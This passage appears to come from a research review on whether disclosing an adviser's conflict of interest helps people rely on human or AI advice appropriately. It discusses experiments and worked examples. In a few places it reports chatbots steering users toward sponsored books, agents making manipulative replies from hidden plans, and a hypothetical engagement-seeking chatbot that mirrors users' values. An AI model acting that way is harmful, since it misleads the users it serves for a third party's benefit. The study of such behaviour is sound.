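There is much more research on human advisers, such as doctors who receive money from drug companies. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviews experiments in which disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest left people worse off. In one of these, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had better information. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make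 up for it, so the advisers earned more and the estimators earned less than without disclosure.

Made-up numbers show how a more sceptical listener can end up further from the truth:

error = adviser's exaggeration − listener's discount

Suppose the jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $26 and the listener takes off $2, so the listener's estimate of $24 is $4 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $31 and the listener takes off $5, so the estimate of $26 is $6 too high. Disclosure helps only if it increases the discount by more than it increases the exaggeration.

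Advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discounting they expect from listeners, or because they feel that biased advice is fairer once the listener has been warned. A smaller group toned their advice down because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In another experiment, people chose between two dice rolls with different prizes, and roll A was worth more than twice as much on average as roll B. Some advisers would win a prize only if the other person chose B. Among people whose adviser recommended B, 52% chose it when they didn't know about this incentive, and 81% chose it when the adviser had disclosed the incentive. Those who knew trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

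In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments on this pressure. People were less likely to follow bad advice if they could decide in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict of interest secretly from someone other than the adviser. Part of this pressure is the worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation, which is called "insinuation anxiety" (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018).

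Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't always lower trust either. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought the disclosure over. According to *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), disclosure can go wrong either by lowering trust while increasing compliance or by increasing trust.

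Much of this may not apply to AI. In the book experiment, labels didn't backfire, though they didn't clearly help either. The chatbots promoted sponsored books in much the same way with and without labels, although they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a mark of quality. If the adviser in the coin example had also kept to $26, the more sceptical listener would have been only $1 off. Turning down a chatbot's suggestion also offends nobody, though users who see the chatbot as a companion might still feel awkward. None of the AI experiments above measured whether users felt pressure to accept a suggestion.

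Other obstacles apply to both human and AI advisers. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, points out that people can use a disclosure only if they can estimate how much the conflict of interest has affected the advice and correct for it. Loewenstein and colleagues write that this requires "a mental model of advisor behavior". Knowing the goal is therefore not enough. For example, a driver who knows that a route planner favours shops that pay it still has to know roughly how many minutes it will add to a trip to take the driver past them.

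Correcting for the bias is hard even for people who know about it. In an experiment that Cain describes, people computed a "date" from their phone number and then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their estimates leaned towards this date, although it was obviously irrelevant. A biased recommendation is at least relevant, so it should be even harder to ignore.

People gave less weight to an adviser with a conflict of interest when they also heard from one without. This happened only when both advisers disclosed whether they had a conflict, the biased advice was clearly biased, and the two pieces of advice arrived together.

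Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many laboratory experiments in which disclosure works make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The same criticism could apply to the DISARM interface, which used the agent's own plan to point out individual manipulative replies.

### Advisers that share a decision or a value

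People can also form an impression of an adviser's aims from the reasons it gives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people in the US and UK completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The table shows the replies to this dilemma for a person who values caring for others above achievement, and how often, across all eight dilemmas, people picked each kind of adviser as the one they would want to ask.

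| Adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision and the values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Only the decision | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Only the values | Stay at home and prepare | Friendships last if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

The study did not include an adviser that shared neither. The paper interprets the results to mean that people like to hear an alternative, as long as it rests on values they hold.

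A simpler explanation, that people chose advisers who recommended the option they wanted, fits the results just as well. Two of the three advisers recommended the same option, so people who wanted that option had two advisers to choose from, while people who wanted the other had only one. If people ignored the reasons completely and preferred the option that matched their questionnaire answers 60% of the time, they would pick the three advisers 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, almost exactly as they did. The results can't rule this out because the questionnaire measured general values, not which option people preferred. When two advisers made the same recommendation, sharing the person's values made no significant difference (31% compared with 29%, p = .54). A fourth adviser, with the other recommendation and the other value, would have helped to distinguish between the explanations.

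The values-only adviser lost its lead when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what each would recommend. People also turned down all three advisers more often as the AI's role grew, in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message, and 38% about who should act on their behalf. People with one clearly dominant value in the dilemmas were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. All these choices were hypothetical.

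Studies of perceived value similarity test whether people trust an agent more if it seems to share their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which shared values fostered trust between people, and a 2021 paper by Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman that studies the same question for AI agents. Values may affect reliance differently from trust. According to the title of a 2026 paper by Gao and colleagues, framing an AI with values reduces reliance on it in writing tasks.

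People can also see an AI as similar to themselves without knowing its goal. A chatbot built to keep people talking, for example, could appeal to the user's own values in every reply, and every user would then think it was very like them.

In dice-game experiments on advice, people can earn more by lying about what they rolled, and researchers test whether AI-written advice makes them more or less honest than human-written advice. These experiments don't show whether knowing an AI's goals changes reliance, because participants may learn who wrote the advice but not what the writer was trying to achieve. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) also compares the two sources, and according to its full title, neither changed people's behaviour when they had an incentive. People can't infer an AI's aim just from knowing that advice comes from an AI, since the same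 model can advise honestly for one company and push products for another.

### Less trust, less reliance or better reliance?

Knowing an AI's goal could change people's trust in it without changing how far they rely on it, or change their reliance without making it more appropriate. Suppose a travel chatbot earns commission from one hotel chain. In 100 requests, it recommends the chain 40 times, and the chain is the traveller's best choice in 24 of those. Its other 60 recommendations are all the best choice. Travellers who reject a recommendation and search for themselves find the best hotel half the time.

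| Traveller | Trust | Recommendations followed | Best hotel booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the commission | High | 100 | 84 |
| Knows, and rejects the chain every time | Lower | 60 | 80 |
| Knows, and can tell which 16 are bad | Lower | 84 | 92 |

Both travellers who know about the commission trust and rely on the chatbot less. One of them books worse hotels than the traveller who doesn't know about the commission.

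The evidence is strongest for an effect on trust. Explicit disclosures about an AI's aims or tendencies lowered trust in both AI experiments that measured it, by a lot with DISARM and a little with the banners. These results have little bearing on Lee and See's claim that trust based on motives is less fragile, because no participants learned that an AI had good motives.

The evidence on reliance is weaker because most of the AI experiments measured beliefs or intentions. The book experiment is the only one above in which people knew an AI's aim while making a choice they expected to have real consequences, and the effect was small and uncertain.

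These studies don't test whether knowing an AI's goals makes people's reliance on it more appropriate. Every agent in the DISARM experiment had a harmful aim, so a person who rejected everything would have looked perfectly protected. A fair test would also need an honest agent, or one that usually gives good advice, to show whether people who know about goals can still accept good advice. The dice-roll experiment with human advisers comes closer because one roll was clearly better. In that experiment, disclosure led more people to follow bad advice.

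None of these studies reports both how accurately people understood an AI's goal and whether those same people relied on it better. Smith and colleagues came close by asking everyone, before revealing the hidden incentive, to describe in their own words what the agent had been trying to achieve. However, they used the answers only in exploratory analysis and don't report how many people were right.

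Salvi and colleagues recorded which book each person chose and whether that person could identify the sponsored ones. Their main results are group averages, which can't show whether the people who noticed the steering were the ones who resisted it. Even a clear link between noticing and resisting would be hard to interpret, because people were asked about the steering after they had chosen. Someone who was pleased with the sponsored book they had just picked might not want to say that a chatbot had talked them into it.
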